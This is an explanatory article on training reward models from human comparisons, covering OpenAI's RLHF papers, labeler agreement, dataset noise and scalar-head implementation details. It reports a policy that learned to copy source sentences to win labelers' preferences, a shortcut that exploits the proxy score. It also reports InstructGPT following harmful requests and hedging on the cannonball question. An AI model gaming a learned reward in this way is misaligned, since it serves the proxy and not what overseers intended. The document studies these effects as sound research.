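# Reward models with a scalar head: training a language model to score text from human comparisons

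## What a reward model is and where the method came from

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. It is trained to give higher numbers to the responses people prefer. Its main use is training language models, the programs behind chatbots and writing assistants. A language model may write millions of responses during training, far more than people could grade, so a reward model trained on thousands of human judgements grades them instead. In the standard version, the reward model is itself a language model with a new, much smaller last layer. Researchers at OpenAI developed this version in three papers between 2019 and 2022, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* still presents it as the default.

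A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token it computes a long vector, the hidden state, and its output layer turns that vector into a probability for every token that could come next. Pretraining runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the model's parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used a model whose hidden state has 1,280 entries and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the output layer returns 50,257 numbers. A reward model replaces the output layer with a scalar head, a linear layer that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a learned weight and adds up the products to give one number. The pretrained network underneath is called the backbone.

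A pretrained language model continues text, and two kinds of further training can adapt it to a task. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it further to predict the next token, using example responses that people wrote. Reinforcement learning needs no examples. It trains a program, called the policy, by rewarding its actions and making those that earned more reward more likely. For text, the policy is the language model, each token is an action, and the reward comes when the response is complete. An Atari game has points to use as the reward, but a summary or a piece of advice has no built-in score, so the reward model provides one.

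### What likelihood and word overlap miss

The loss in supervised fine-tuning is a sum over the tokens of each human-written example. Each token adds −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token, and the sum doesn't account for how much the token matters. For example, a man asks Reddit for tips before his first ever date, at the beach, and his own summary of the post includes the words "beach" and "terrified". If each word is a single token and the model gave each a probability of 5 per cent, each adds about 3.0 to the loss. The loss is the same whether the rest of the probability went to a harmless near-synonym, such as "scared" for "terrified", or to a falsehood, such as "cinema" for "beach".

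The post comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), which lists this failure to distinguish important errors from unimportant ones first among the faults of likelihood training. The paper adds that the training pushes the model to put probability on every example, including poor ones like the young man's summary, which mentions a first date "after 3 years in a relationship" but leaves out that he had never been on one. Another problem appears only in use, when the model continues its own text instead of a person's and so works from text unlike its training data. The mismatch is even clearer for a general assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) points out that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully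 and safely.

Researchers could also use overlap with a reference text as the reward. ROUGE, the usual measure for summaries, counts how many of the reference's n-grams (runs of n words) reappear in the new summary, and by 2019 several groups had used reinforcement learning to raise ROUGE scores. In *Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries*, Böhm, Gao and colleagues (2019) took 500 news articles with five summaries each and compared each summary's ROUGE score with its average rating from five crowd workers. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orderings and 0 for unrelated ones, was between 0.26 and 0.29, depending on the variant of ROUGE. Only about 40 per cent of the summaries with good ROUGE scores were also good by the raters' standard.

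Some of that shortfall must be noise in the ratings, which used a three-point scale, but not all of it, because a score that Böhm and colleagues learned from the same ratings reached 0.51 on summaries held out of its training. ROUGE does much better when researchers average it over many documents to rank whole systems. Reinforcement learning needs scores for single summaries of a single document, and ROUGE is weak at that. It also gets weaker as models improve. Stiennon and colleagues found that ROUGE matched their labelers' judgments (labelers are the people they paid to judge summaries) about 57 per cent of the time on summaries from supervised models, but only about 50 per cent, the rate expected by chance, on summaries from a model trained on human feedback. Outside summarisation there may be no sensible reference text. Li, Weston and Roller (2019), in *ACUTE-EVAL*, give the example of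 the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share hardly any words.

### One post, two summaries, two scores

The alternative is to learn the reward from people's judgements. Stiennon and colleagues did this in three stages, which Ouyang and colleagues adopted. The beach post can illustrate each stage.

The first stage is supervised fine-tuning on example summaries. Reddit already had these, because posters often add a short "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read) to their posts. After this stage, the model writes passable summaries.

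In the second stage, people compare summaries of the same post. Summary A of the beach post mentions a date with a girl the writer met a few days ago and asks what to bring and what to do. Summary B adds that this is his first ever date and that they will cycle there. Both summaries are real outputs from the work of Stiennon and colleagues; the rest of the example is invented. A labeler reads the post and both summaries and picks B. The reward model scores the post with A at 0.4 and the post with B at 1.2. The method relates these scores to the labeler's choice through the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the log odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference between their scores. The difference here is 0.8, so the predicted probability that a labeler prefers B is 1/(1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made more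 probable, which in this case widens the gap between the two scores.

Scores of 100.4 and 101.2 would have given the same 0.69, because only the difference between the scores matters. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares such scores to Elo points in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other. A score of 1.2 therefore doesn't show whether B is a good summary or just the better of two bad ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats the score as a proxy fitted to comparisons, not as an absolute measurement.

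The third stage is reinforcement learning. The policy starts as a copy of the fine-tuned model. It writes a summary of a post, the reward model scores the summary, and PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) shifts the policy towards summaries that score well. A KL penalty, subtracted from the reward, grows as the policy's output probabilities move away from those of its starting model. Labelers take no part in this loop, which reduces the amount of human labeling needed. Ziegler and colleagues trained their policies on two million responses, but for their simpler tasks 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train the reward model. Labelers can then compare outputs of the improved policy, and the second and third stages can run again.

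### Why people compare instead of rating

Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to compare summaries rather than mark each one out of seven. A footnote explains, without figures, that people in early experiments found it hard to make consistent fine distinctions when giving an absolute number, and that comparisons were almost as useful on synthetic tasks. Christiano and colleagues had reported much the same for video clips, where comparisons were easier for people in some domains and equally useful for learning. Stiennon and colleagues also chose comparisons, citing Li and colleagues, who identify two problems with ratings. Each annotator uses the scale with a different bias and spread, and the first systems an annotator sees become an anchor for the later ones. Comparisons remove the first problem, because a harsh marker and a lenient one can still agree on which of two texts is better.

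The most direct evidence comes from an older paper, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (2014), in which Shah, Parekh and colleagues ran seven experiments with 100 crowd workers each. They randomly assigned each worker to give numbers or to choose between two items, then converted the numbers into orderings so that both groups' answers had the same form. Workers who chose between items made fewer errors and took less time in all seven experiments. For distances between cities, their error rate was 17 per cent, against 46 per cent for workers who gave numbers, and their median time was 84 seconds against 305. The advantage was smallest on the task closest to judging prose, which was rating advertising taglines. That task had no right answer, so Shah and colleagues measured disagreement between workers, which was 29 per cent for choosing and 31 per cent for giving numbers. They also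 stress that a comparison carries only one bit of information, while a score from 0 to 100 can carry several. Comparisons are better only if their noise is low enough to make up for that.

Comparisons lost their advantage over ratings in machine translation. Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018), in *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, had 16 people rate 800 translations on a five-point scale and 14 people choose between the same translations in pairs. Agreement between raters, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for choices. Rescaling each person's ratings to a common mean and spread raised the figure for ratings to 0.28. After Kreutzer and colleagues dropped the least self-consistent raters, agreement was 0.51 for ratings and 0.39 for choices, and a reward model trained on ratings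 tracked translation quality better than one trained on choices. The groups were small (eight and five people after the filtering), and rescaling works only if each person has rated enough items to show how they use the scale. Still, the study shows that much of the trouble with ratings can be corrected. *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks* (2020) criticizes the OpenAI work for advertising comparisons without evaluating how reliable they were. That criticism is too strong, since both Ziegler and Stiennon report how often their labelers agreed, but agreement among people who compare doesn't show whether ratings would have done worse.

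Ratings and comparisons may also measure different things. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected both separately for the same pairs of language-model responses and found that they disagreed for 58 per cent of the pairs. "Equal" was a permitted answer, so that figure includes pairs with tied ratings but a clear choice. Annotators tended to rate denser responses higher when they saw them singly, and to favour accuracy when they saw two side by side. When people evaluated by comparing, a system built on comparisons beat the original model by 11.2 points and one built on ratings beat it by 5.3, but the two systems came out about level when people evaluated by rating.

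In *The Benefits of Diversity* (February 2026), Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues conclude that most published findings favour comparisons over ratings. They know of only one paper that argues the reverse, though the translation study surely belongs on that side too. They propose collecting both, since ratings are quick to give but bunch at the top of the scale, where comparisons can still separate the best items. For a reward model, the case for comparisons is decent but not overwhelming, and it rests as much on convenience as on accuracy. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes, only the difference between two rewards matters in this training, so annotators don't have to keep a rating scale consistent over weeks of work.

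### From backgammon to InstructGPT

Researchers trained neural networks on choices long before large language models existed. Tesauro (1988), in *Connectionist Learning of Expert Preferences by Comparison Training*, gave a network two backgammon alternatives and trained it to output which one an expert judged better. Such a network could be inconsistent, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, though Tesauro noted that a suitable set-up rules this out. A model that scores each item separately avoids the problem because its preferences follow the order of the scores. The idea became routine in search engines under the name "learning to rank". Burges, Shaked and colleagues (2005), in *Learning to Rank using Gradient Descent*, trained a neural ranking function with a probabilistic cost and tested it on data from a commercial search engine. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward modelling to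 this field.

Christiano and colleagues brought the learned score into modern reinforcement learning. Earlier researchers had learned rewards from preferences, but only on small problems with hand-designed features. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the reward and the policy, on simulated robots and Atari games, and asked people to compare clips one to two seconds long. They wanted to train behaviour that a person can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or write down as a formula. With about an hour of this feedback, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. A follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), added expert demonstrations. The policy first imitated the expert and then improved on the imitation with a learned reward. The later method for text also starts with imitation and then uses a learned reward.

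Two groups applied the approach to summaries at about the same time in 2019. Böhm and colleagues used human ratings to train a reward model that needs only the document and its summary, not a reference summary. They kept their pretrained text encoder fixed and trained a small network on top of it. They tried predicting either the rating itself or which of two summaries had the higher rating, and the second generally worked better. So training on pairs can help even when people give ratings instead of comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues started the reward model and the policy from the same pretrained language model and fine-tuned both. Their labelers picked the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading each prompt over more options.

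Stiennon and colleagues kept that design but used larger models, collected comparisons in large batches rather than continuously, and supervised their labelers much more closely. Ouyang and colleagues extended the method from a single task to whatever users of OpenAI's models asked for, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about forty contractors, chosen by a screening test, to write the examples and rank the outputs. They said explicitly that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of these contractors and of the researchers who instructed them, rather than to human values in general.

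## Collecting the human comparisons

Before collecting comparisons for a reward model, researchers must decide which prompts to use, which models write the responses, how many responses a labeler sees at once, who the labelers are, and how to check their work. OpenAI's researchers changed almost all of these choices between 2019 and 2022, largely because of problems in their first attempt.

### The summariser that learned to copy

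Ziegler and colleagues trained summarisers on Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. They bought their labels from Scale AI, whose freelancers picked the best of four summaries. The short written instructions described a good summary as useful and accurate on the important points, and a bad one as including information that isn't in the text. The researchers supplemented these instructions with about 100 example comparisons of their own.

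After 60,000 labels, labelers preferred the policy's summaries to those of a supervised model for 97 per cent of Reddit posts and 80 per cent of news articles. They also preferred them to human-written summaries, for 96 and 84 per cent respectively. The only method that beat the policy was a baseline that copies the first three sentences of the text. The policy had learned to do nearly the same thing, copying whole sentences 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent of the time on news articles, although nothing in its design favoured copying.

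The policy copied selectively. Its Reddit summaries began with the first three words of the post 28 per cent of the time, but only 0.2 per cent when the post opened with a word like "hi" or "so". Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset and found 26 and 29 of the policy's accurate, compared with 8 and 19 of the supervised model's. In one sense, copying was consistent with the researchers' instructions, which penalised invented information and didn't mention copying.

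Accuracy doesn't explain why labelers preferred copied sentences to summaries written by people, though. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that the labelers were judging something other than the quality the researchers had in mind. They suggested that labelers could work quickly by mostly checking whether sentences were copied from the post. They gave no direct evidence for this, such as labeling times, but the agreement figures are consistent with it. On Reddit posts, two researchers picked the same summary out of four 61 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance. A researcher and a labeler agreed 46 per cent of the time according to the main text, but 38 per cent according to a table in the appendix. The table gives 46 per cent for pairs of labelers, so the main text probably took its figure from the wrong row. If 38 per cent is right, labelers agreed with each other more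 than with the researchers, as they would if they shared a shortcut. On a simpler task, choosing the happiest continuation of a story, labelers agreed more with the researchers than with each other.

### Online, offline and batched collection

The researchers missed the problem partly because of how they collected the labels. They collected them online, meaning while the policy was training. The system kept sampling summaries from the current policy and sending them to Scale, and it retrained the reward model 19 times as the labels came in. In offline collection, labelers judge only the original model's outputs, before reinforcement learning starts. This is simpler, but the policy may drift towards text unlike anything the reward model saw in training.

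For continuing stories in a happy or a descriptive style, 5,000 offline labels worked as well as 5,000 online ones. For summaries, labelers preferred the online policy's output to the offline policy's about 65 per cent of the time on both datasets, and the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries. The Reddit figure is 71 per cent in the paper's introduction but 64 per cent in its results table. The size of the advantage is uncertain because training runs varied considerably and the researchers couldn't afford to repeat them with human labels.

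Online collection made quality control much harder. Scale mixed in benchmark questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed, and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. The benchmark summaries came from the original model, so as the policy changed, the benchmark questions became distinguishable from the real ones. By the time Scale identified a poor worker, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's answers. A bug in any part of the system also broke the whole training run.

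Ziegler and colleagues proposed batched collection as the middle ground. Labelers judge a batch of outputs from the starting model, and researchers train the reward model on those judgments, then hold it fixed while they train the policy against it. The next batch comes from the new policy. The reward model is therefore still trained on the newer policy's text, and the researchers have time to check labels before using them. Ziegler and colleagues also proposed that labelers could describe a problem or suggest a correction. This would be easier to agree on, because two people may disagree about which fault in a summary is worst but still accept that the other has found a real one. The two later OpenAI papers adopted the batches but left this second idea to future work.

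### Closer supervision in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues first changed the prompts, training only on Reddit posts because copying the opening of a news article is such a strong baseline. Their own carefully trained labelers also preferred the first three sentences of an article to the reference summary. The researchers reviewed a sample of 143 of these judgments and generally agreed with them. In the 20 cases where labelers preferred the copied opening most strongly, 13 of the reference summaries left out a key point and 10 contained information that wasn't in the article. The references came from the highlights on news sites, which often assume that the reader has seen the headline. So some of what looked like bad labeling of news in 2019 was probably fair. The 2019 labeling of Reddit posts probably wasn't, because those labelers preferred copied openings to the posters' own summaries 97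 per cent of the time, while the 2020 labelers gave simple copying poor marks.

The Reddit dataset had about three million posts. The researchers removed duplicates, posts longer than 512 tokens, posts on topics such as suicide, and posts from forums that most people wouldn't understand. They also required the poster's own summary to be 24 to 48 tokens long, so that summary length would affect the comparisons less. That left 123,169 posts, roughly two thirds of them about relationships.

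The researchers hired labelers through the freelancing site Upwork and two labeling services, Scale and Lionbridge. They paid labelers by the hour rather than per comparison, which gave them less reason to rush. Before hiring most of the labelers, the researchers made many comparisons themselves and discussed disagreements with a few early labelers. New labelers then went through paid training, which sometimes showed them immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept only those who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. The instructions listed six qualities, roughly in order of importance: capturing the essence of the post, clarity, accuracy, serving the same purpose as the post, concision and style.

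Before seeing the post, labelers read each summary and wrote a "naive interpretation" of what it seemed to mean. For example, the young man's own summary of the beach post mentions a "first date after 3 years in a relationship". A labeler who had already read the post would know that he had never been on a date, and might not notice that the summary suggests a man returning to dating after a break-up. Labelers then compared the summaries against the post, using a nine-point scale that ran from confidence in one summary to confidence in the other. The researchers trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred. They used the confidence values to keep the more reliable comparisons in the validation set, the held-out data they used to choose between reward models.

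Between 10 and 20 per cent of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, so the researchers could measure agreement and show labelers where they differed. They handled hard cases through a chat room, office hours and video calls, and dismissed the weakest performers. They also watched for labeler drift, a gradual change in the standards labelers apply. Most batches included comparisons between the supervised model's summaries and the posters' own, and the share that each won stayed roughly constant.

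### How much agreement is enough?

On pairs of summaries from one supervised model, labelers agreed with researchers 77 per cent of the time (±2 points), and researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent of the time (±4 points). The margins of error overlap, so labelers matched the researchers' judgment about as well as another researcher would. Across all the training data, labelers and researchers agreed about 73 per cent of the time. The much lower figures from 2019 are not directly comparable, because random choice gives 50 per cent agreement with two summaries and 25 per cent with four.

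Agreement varied with the labeler and the pair, from about 65 per cent for the weakest labelers on the hardest comparisons (two summaries from the same policy) to about 85 per cent for the best labelers on the easiest. Researchers agreed about 95 per cent of the time when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. This suggests that disagreement came more from details one person had missed than from fixed differences in taste, although the researchers may also have persuaded each other.

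Stiennon and colleagues found that a majority vote of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. But collecting three labels per comparison means a third as many comparisons for the same work, and they usually collected one. The reward model learned less from low-confidence labels than from confident ones, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the workers who agreed least with others brought no gain. A label that is right 65 per cent of the time still carries some information, and these labelers had already passed a selection process.

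### Which models write the responses

The researchers trained four successive versions of the reward model, each on all the comparisons collected up to that point. Some of the summaries came from best-of-N sampling, which draws N summaries from a model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. The table shows how the mixture grew.

| Version | Comparisons in total | New sources of summaries |
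|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,790 | posters' own summaries; a first supervised model |
| 2 | 41,914 | two newer supervised models; best of 8 |
| 3 | 47,145 | another supervised model; best of 8 and of 63; a first policy trained with PPO |
| 4 | 64,709 | two more supervised models; best of 8 up to best of 512; three more policies trained with PPO |

The published dataset is slightly larger, with 64,832 comparisons. In the last version, about 44 per cent of the comparisons were between a model's summary and the poster's own, and fewer than a quarter involved a policy trained with PPO. In the final round, by contrast, about half of the 17,564 new comparisons were between two summaries from the same PPO policy. A reward model needs such pairs because it will have to rank many similar summaries from a policy that has already improved. People also find these pairs the hardest to judge, so this data was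 the noisiest. Stiennon and colleagues did not plan the mixture systematically and think a simpler one would probably have worked.

### Prompts from customers, and longer rankings

InstructGPT had to handle whatever OpenAI's customers typed, so Ouyang and colleagues needed prompts of every kind. Customers rarely sent plain instructions to the original GPT-3, which was only pretrained, so the researchers asked labelers to write the first prompts. Labelers wrote any tasks they could think of, instructions with several worked examples, and prompts based on the uses people had described when applying for access to OpenAI's models. These prompts trained an early InstructGPT, which OpenAI offered on its Playground, a web page for trying out models. Later prompts came from customers there, who saw a notice that OpenAI might use their data for training.

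The reward model's training set had 33,207 prompts, of which labelers wrote 6,623 and customers 26,584. Almost half of the customer prompts asked for a piece of writing, 12 per cent were open questions, 11 per cent asked for ideas and only 4 per cent asked for a summary. About 96 per cent of the dataset was in English. The researchers removed near-duplicates and personal information, and took at most 200 prompts from any one user. They also put all of each user's prompts in the same set (training, validation or test), though the appendix says they did this by organisation. Otherwise, 50 versions of one customer's request could have been split between the training and test sets, and the reward model would have seemed to generalise better than it did.

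Labelers saw four to nine responses to each prompt, most from supervised models and some from policies trained with PPO. They first rated each response from 1 to 7 and answered questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice, and then ranked them all. A ranking of K responses contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four responses give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The 2019 labelers only picked the best of four responses, which showed that it beat the other three but not how those three ranked. The 33,207 prompts therefore gave between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, before the researchers dropped the pairs that labelers had marked as ties. Pairs from the same ranking are strongly correlated, so they give less information than the same number of separate comparisons.

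The researchers hired roughly 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. In the screening test, candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, with a soft cutoff of 75 per cent agreement with the researchers' judgments. They also wrote replies to delicate prompts, which had to earn an average score of about 6 out of 7, and said for which topics or cultural groups they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. This last question partly substituted for choosing a diverse team directly, since the researchers couldn't legally hire contractors by demographic group.

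The selected labelers agreed with each other 72.6 per cent of the time, while a separate group, hired from the same companies without the screening test, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. So the screening doesn't seem to have raised agreement, although its main purpose was to find people who would notice harmful content. The 2019 labelers also showed that high agreement doesn't prove the labels are good.

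The instructions probably mattered as much as the choice of people. When labeling the training data, contractors put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those but had put off the hard decision about when a model should refuse a request. The reward model therefore learned to favor helpfulness, and InstructGPT, unsurprisingly, usually followed instructions even when the result could do harm. Ouyang and colleagues also asked labelers to reward humility about what is known, and suspected that this made the model hedge too much. For example, when asked what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that there was no way to predict this accurately.

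### Whose preferences the labels record

Nineteen of the InstructGPT labelers answered a voluntary survey. About three quarters were under 35. Twenty-two per cent were Filipino, 22 per cent Bangladeshi and 17 per cent American. In a similar survey of 21 labelers for the 2020 summaries, 45 per cent were American and 30 per cent Filipino. Neither group is a representative sample of the people who use language models.

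The comparisons also reflected the preferences of people other than the labelers. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the instructions and settled the unclear cases. Customers decided what the prompts were about, and for most of the project OpenAI picked its customers from a waitlist that had started with its own employees, which skewed the group towards those employees' networks. The people who would eventually read the responses had no direct say. Labelers saw only the prompt, not where the response would appear, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

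When most comparisons have only one label, the data can't show which prompts divide people and which are merely hard to judge. If 70 per cent of labelers would prefer a blunt answer and 30 per cent a gentle one, a reward model trained on enough such prompts learns to score the blunt answer higher, and its ranking doesn't reflect the minority's view. Ouyang and colleagues suggest, but did not try, giving more weight to labelers from a group that the text particularly affects, or training models that can adapt to different groups.

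Some newer datasets record disagreement. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses one called MultiPref, which has four labels for each comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the subject and two from ordinary crowdworkers. It also records how strong each preference was and how long the labeler took. The experiments in *ResponseRank* still train on only one of the four labels, drawn at random, because researchers usually have one label per comparison.

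### Cleaning large datasets with AI help

Many developers now start from public datasets, whose quality varies widely, instead of hiring labelers. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 1.4 per cent of labels are wrong in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6 per cent in HelpSteer, 39 per cent in HH-RLHF and 48 per cent in SHP. An error rate of 48 per cent would make SHP's labels hardly better than coin tosses, so the estimates probably count some honest disagreement as error. Still, Wu (2026) found in *Aligning to Illusions* that HH-RLHF's labels matched the choices of 50 new participants only 56 per cent of the time.

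The largest published attempt to clean such data comes from the company Skywork AI. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. Their process had two stages:

- In the first stage, people checked a small set of comparisons and language models labeled a larger one, guided by similar examples that people had checked. A reward model trained on the machine-labeled set and then took a test on the human-checked set. The system looked for new comparisons resembling those it got wrong, and the cycle ran eight times, producing about a million comparisons.
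- In the second stage, people took no part. The system kept a comparison if the best reward model so far agreed with its label, and otherwise asked language models to decide. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked data, provided a further filter.

The quality of the comparisons mattered far more than their number. In a trial with an early version of the dataset, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons did not improve the starting reward model. Trained on about 290,000 cleaned comparisons, a model with 8 billion parameters had a higher average score on six benchmarks than the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion. Many of the rejected comparisons seem to have been labelled the wrong way round. When Liu and colleagues reversed labels among the rejected comparisons and added those comparisons back, their best model's average score on seven benchmarks rose from 85.8 to 88.6.

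They also tested what the human work contributed, though only for the first of the eight cycles. Cleaning by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be chance, while human checking raised it by 2.3. A further experiment varied what the human annotators had to work with, from a starting score of 71.0:

| What annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| The conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
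| Also notes on the task and guidelines for that comparison, drafted by a language model | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a detailed protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The three conditions used different comparisons, and the choice of comparisons alone could shift the score by up to 0.6 points. Unaided human judgment raised the score by only 0.4, which is weak evidence that it helps. Human judgment did help when annotators could look up facts and have code run. The best condition also included AI assistance, although annotators had to make the final decision themselves.

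Filtering helped here but not in the 2020 study, which started from very different data. Stiennon and colleagues removed the less certain answers of people they had selected, trained and supervised. Liu and colleagues filtered other people's datasets, many with labels from language models, and had a separate human-checked set to judge them against. Filtering helps when the labels it removes are mostly wrong, but does some harm when they are only uncertain.

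Labeling with a language model can produce more errors than any single human labeler could. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset with automatic ratings, changed which response was rated better in nearly half of its examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) follows UltraFeedback's rating method but adds a manual check. For mathematics and code, people compare each response with the known answer and mark it "bad" if it is wrong. Subjective tasks, where a learned reward is most useful, often have no known answer to check against.

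Wu asked 50 participants to choose between two chatbot responses and then explain the choice. In 200 cases, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the one they had picked. Participants failed to object in 91 per cent of these cases, and many went on to praise the text they had turned down. This suggests that many of the preferences were weak, and that a written justification is poor evidence that a labeler chose carefully. It doesn't show that the original choices were wrong, since participants made them before the swap.

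Errors on close comparisons may be especially harmful. Wu trained reward models after reversing 30 per cent of the labels in HH-RLHF. Reversing the labels of the clearest pairs left most of the gap between the scores of better and worse responses, but reversing those of the closest pairs almost eliminated it. The test is harsher than real labeling, because a person who guesses on close pairs gets about half of them right, while Wu reversed every label in the chosen set. A habit shared by labelers, such as the 2019 preference for copied text, could have an effect closer to Wu's test by pushing many close decisions the same way. Majority votes wouldn't remove such an error, since the labelers would agree on it. Researchers could catch it by comparing the labelers' choices with their own, as Stiennon and colleagues did throughout their project.

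## Turning a language model into a scorer

To build a reward model, researchers replace one layer of an existing language model and train the whole network on human comparisons. The replacement takes only a few lines of code, but small mistakes in it can produce wrong scores without any error message. The choice of language model also greatly affects accuracy.

### Replacing the output layer

Take a language model whose hidden state has 4,096 entries and whose vocabulary has 50,257 tokens. Its output layer, also called the unembedding layer, has 4,096 × 50,257 weights, or about 206 million. The scalar head that replaces it has 4,096 weights and one added constant, the bias. The score is

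r = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w₄₀₉₆h₄₀₉₆ + b,

where h is a hidden state, w is the list of head weights and b is the bias. Some models, including GPT-2, also use the large matrix to turn input tokens into vectors, and they keep it for that purpose.

Scoring a response then takes four steps:

1. The code joins the prompt and the response into one sequence and adds an end token, a special token that marks where the response stops.
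2. The backbone computes a hidden state at every token.
3. The code picks out the hidden state at the last real token, which should be the end token.
4. The head turns that hidden state into the score.

For the beach post, the sequence consists of the forum's name, the title, the post, the label "TL;DR:" and a summary. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) reproduces the summarisation work of Stiennon and colleagues with open models and documents how the original code prepares this sequence. If the text before the summary exceeds 512 tokens, the code removes the last paragraph of the post instead of cutting it off mid-sentence. In one example, this shortens the text from 519 tokens to 449 and removes the end of the story, so the reward model scores summaries without receiving the post's ending.

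### Reading the score at the end

These language models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at each token depends only on that token and the earlier ones. One summary of the beach post begins "Going on my first ever date tomorrow, cycling to the beach". At the word "date", the hidden state can reflect the post and the summary's first few words, but not the words about cycling. At the last token of the prompt, the hidden state is identical for every summary of the post, so a score from that position couldn't separate a good summary from a bad one. The hidden state can reflect the whole response only at the end of the response.

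Training uses only the score at the end token, so the head's output at other tokens has no defined meaning. Huang and colleagues printed the head's outputs for one summary. The output was between −3.9 and −7.0 at most of the tokens they show, −1.83 at the last word, 0.24 at the question mark after it, and 0.65 at the end token, which is the summary's score.

Padding makes it easy to read the score at the wrong token. Graphics processors handle sequences in batches of equal length, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. The example code in Lambert's textbook counts the real tokens in a sequence and reads the score at that position, which is correct if the padding comes after the text. When a language model generates text in batches, the padding has to come before the prompt. With three padding tokens followed by five real ones, the same code would read the fifth position,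 which holds the second real token. Huang and colleagues adjusted their code for both layouts. After that, the side the padding was on hardly affected the scores, and the average from their largest model differed by about 0.0005.

Many programmers also use the end token as the padding token. Huang and colleagues advise against this because supervised fine-tuning ignores padding, so the model would never learn to end its summaries. Sharing the token can also shift the score, because their code finds the first padding token and steps back by one. It would find the end token and step back to the question mark, returning 0.24 instead of 0.65 in the example above. The reward model learns to score at whichever position the code picks during training, so the shift mainly does harm when different code runs afterwards. The error is then hard to notice because 0.24 looks as plausible as 0.65.

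A response that reaches the length limit before it finishes has no end token, so it has no valid score. Huang and colleagues give such responses a fixed score of −1, as Ziegler and colleagues had done. This also discourages overly long responses, but only if finished responses usually score above −1. On one post, the largest reward model in the reproduction scored the poster's own summary at −1.66 and a supervised model's at −3.42, both below the −1 that an unfinished summary would have received.

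### Starting weights and the bias

The backbone starts with its pretrained weights, but the head is new, so its weights start out random. Stiennon and colleagues drew each one from the normal distribution N(0, 1/(d+1)), where d is the number of entries in the hidden state. The second number in this notation usually stands for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so the formula agrees with the code, which uses a standard deviation of 1/√(d+1). Huang and colleagues treat the two as different and call the formula a typo.

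The rule keeps the initial scores at a reasonable size. Suppose the entries of the hidden state are independent, with mean zero and variance 1. Each product of a weight and an entry has a variance of 1/(d+1), so the sum of d products has a variance of d/(d+1). For d = 4,096 this is 0.9998, which gives the scores a standard deviation of about 1. The scores of two unrelated responses would typically differ by about 1.4, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into an 80 per cent probability that the higher-scoring response is preferred. Two summaries of the same post usually start with closer scores because their hidden states are similar. The untrained model's preferences are therefore arbitrary but fairly weak, and training can easily reverse them. If the weights had a standard deviation of 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of 64, and the model would start out almost certain about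 nearly every pair and wrong about half of them.

Comparisons can't determine the bias, because it cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Huang and colleagues trained one model four times and found that accuracy varied by only about 0.3 percentage points, while the average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 between runs. Researchers therefore fix the zero point after training. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the posters' own summaries averaged 0, and Ouyang and colleagues did the same with responses written by their labelers. Ziegler and colleagues also rescaled the scores, so that the starting model's responses had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1.

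### Training the backbone as well as the head

The OpenAI papers trained the whole network. Freezing the backbone and training only the 4,097 numbers in the head would take much less compute, but the head could then use only the information that a weighted sum can extract from the hidden state, which pretraining shaped for predicting the next token.

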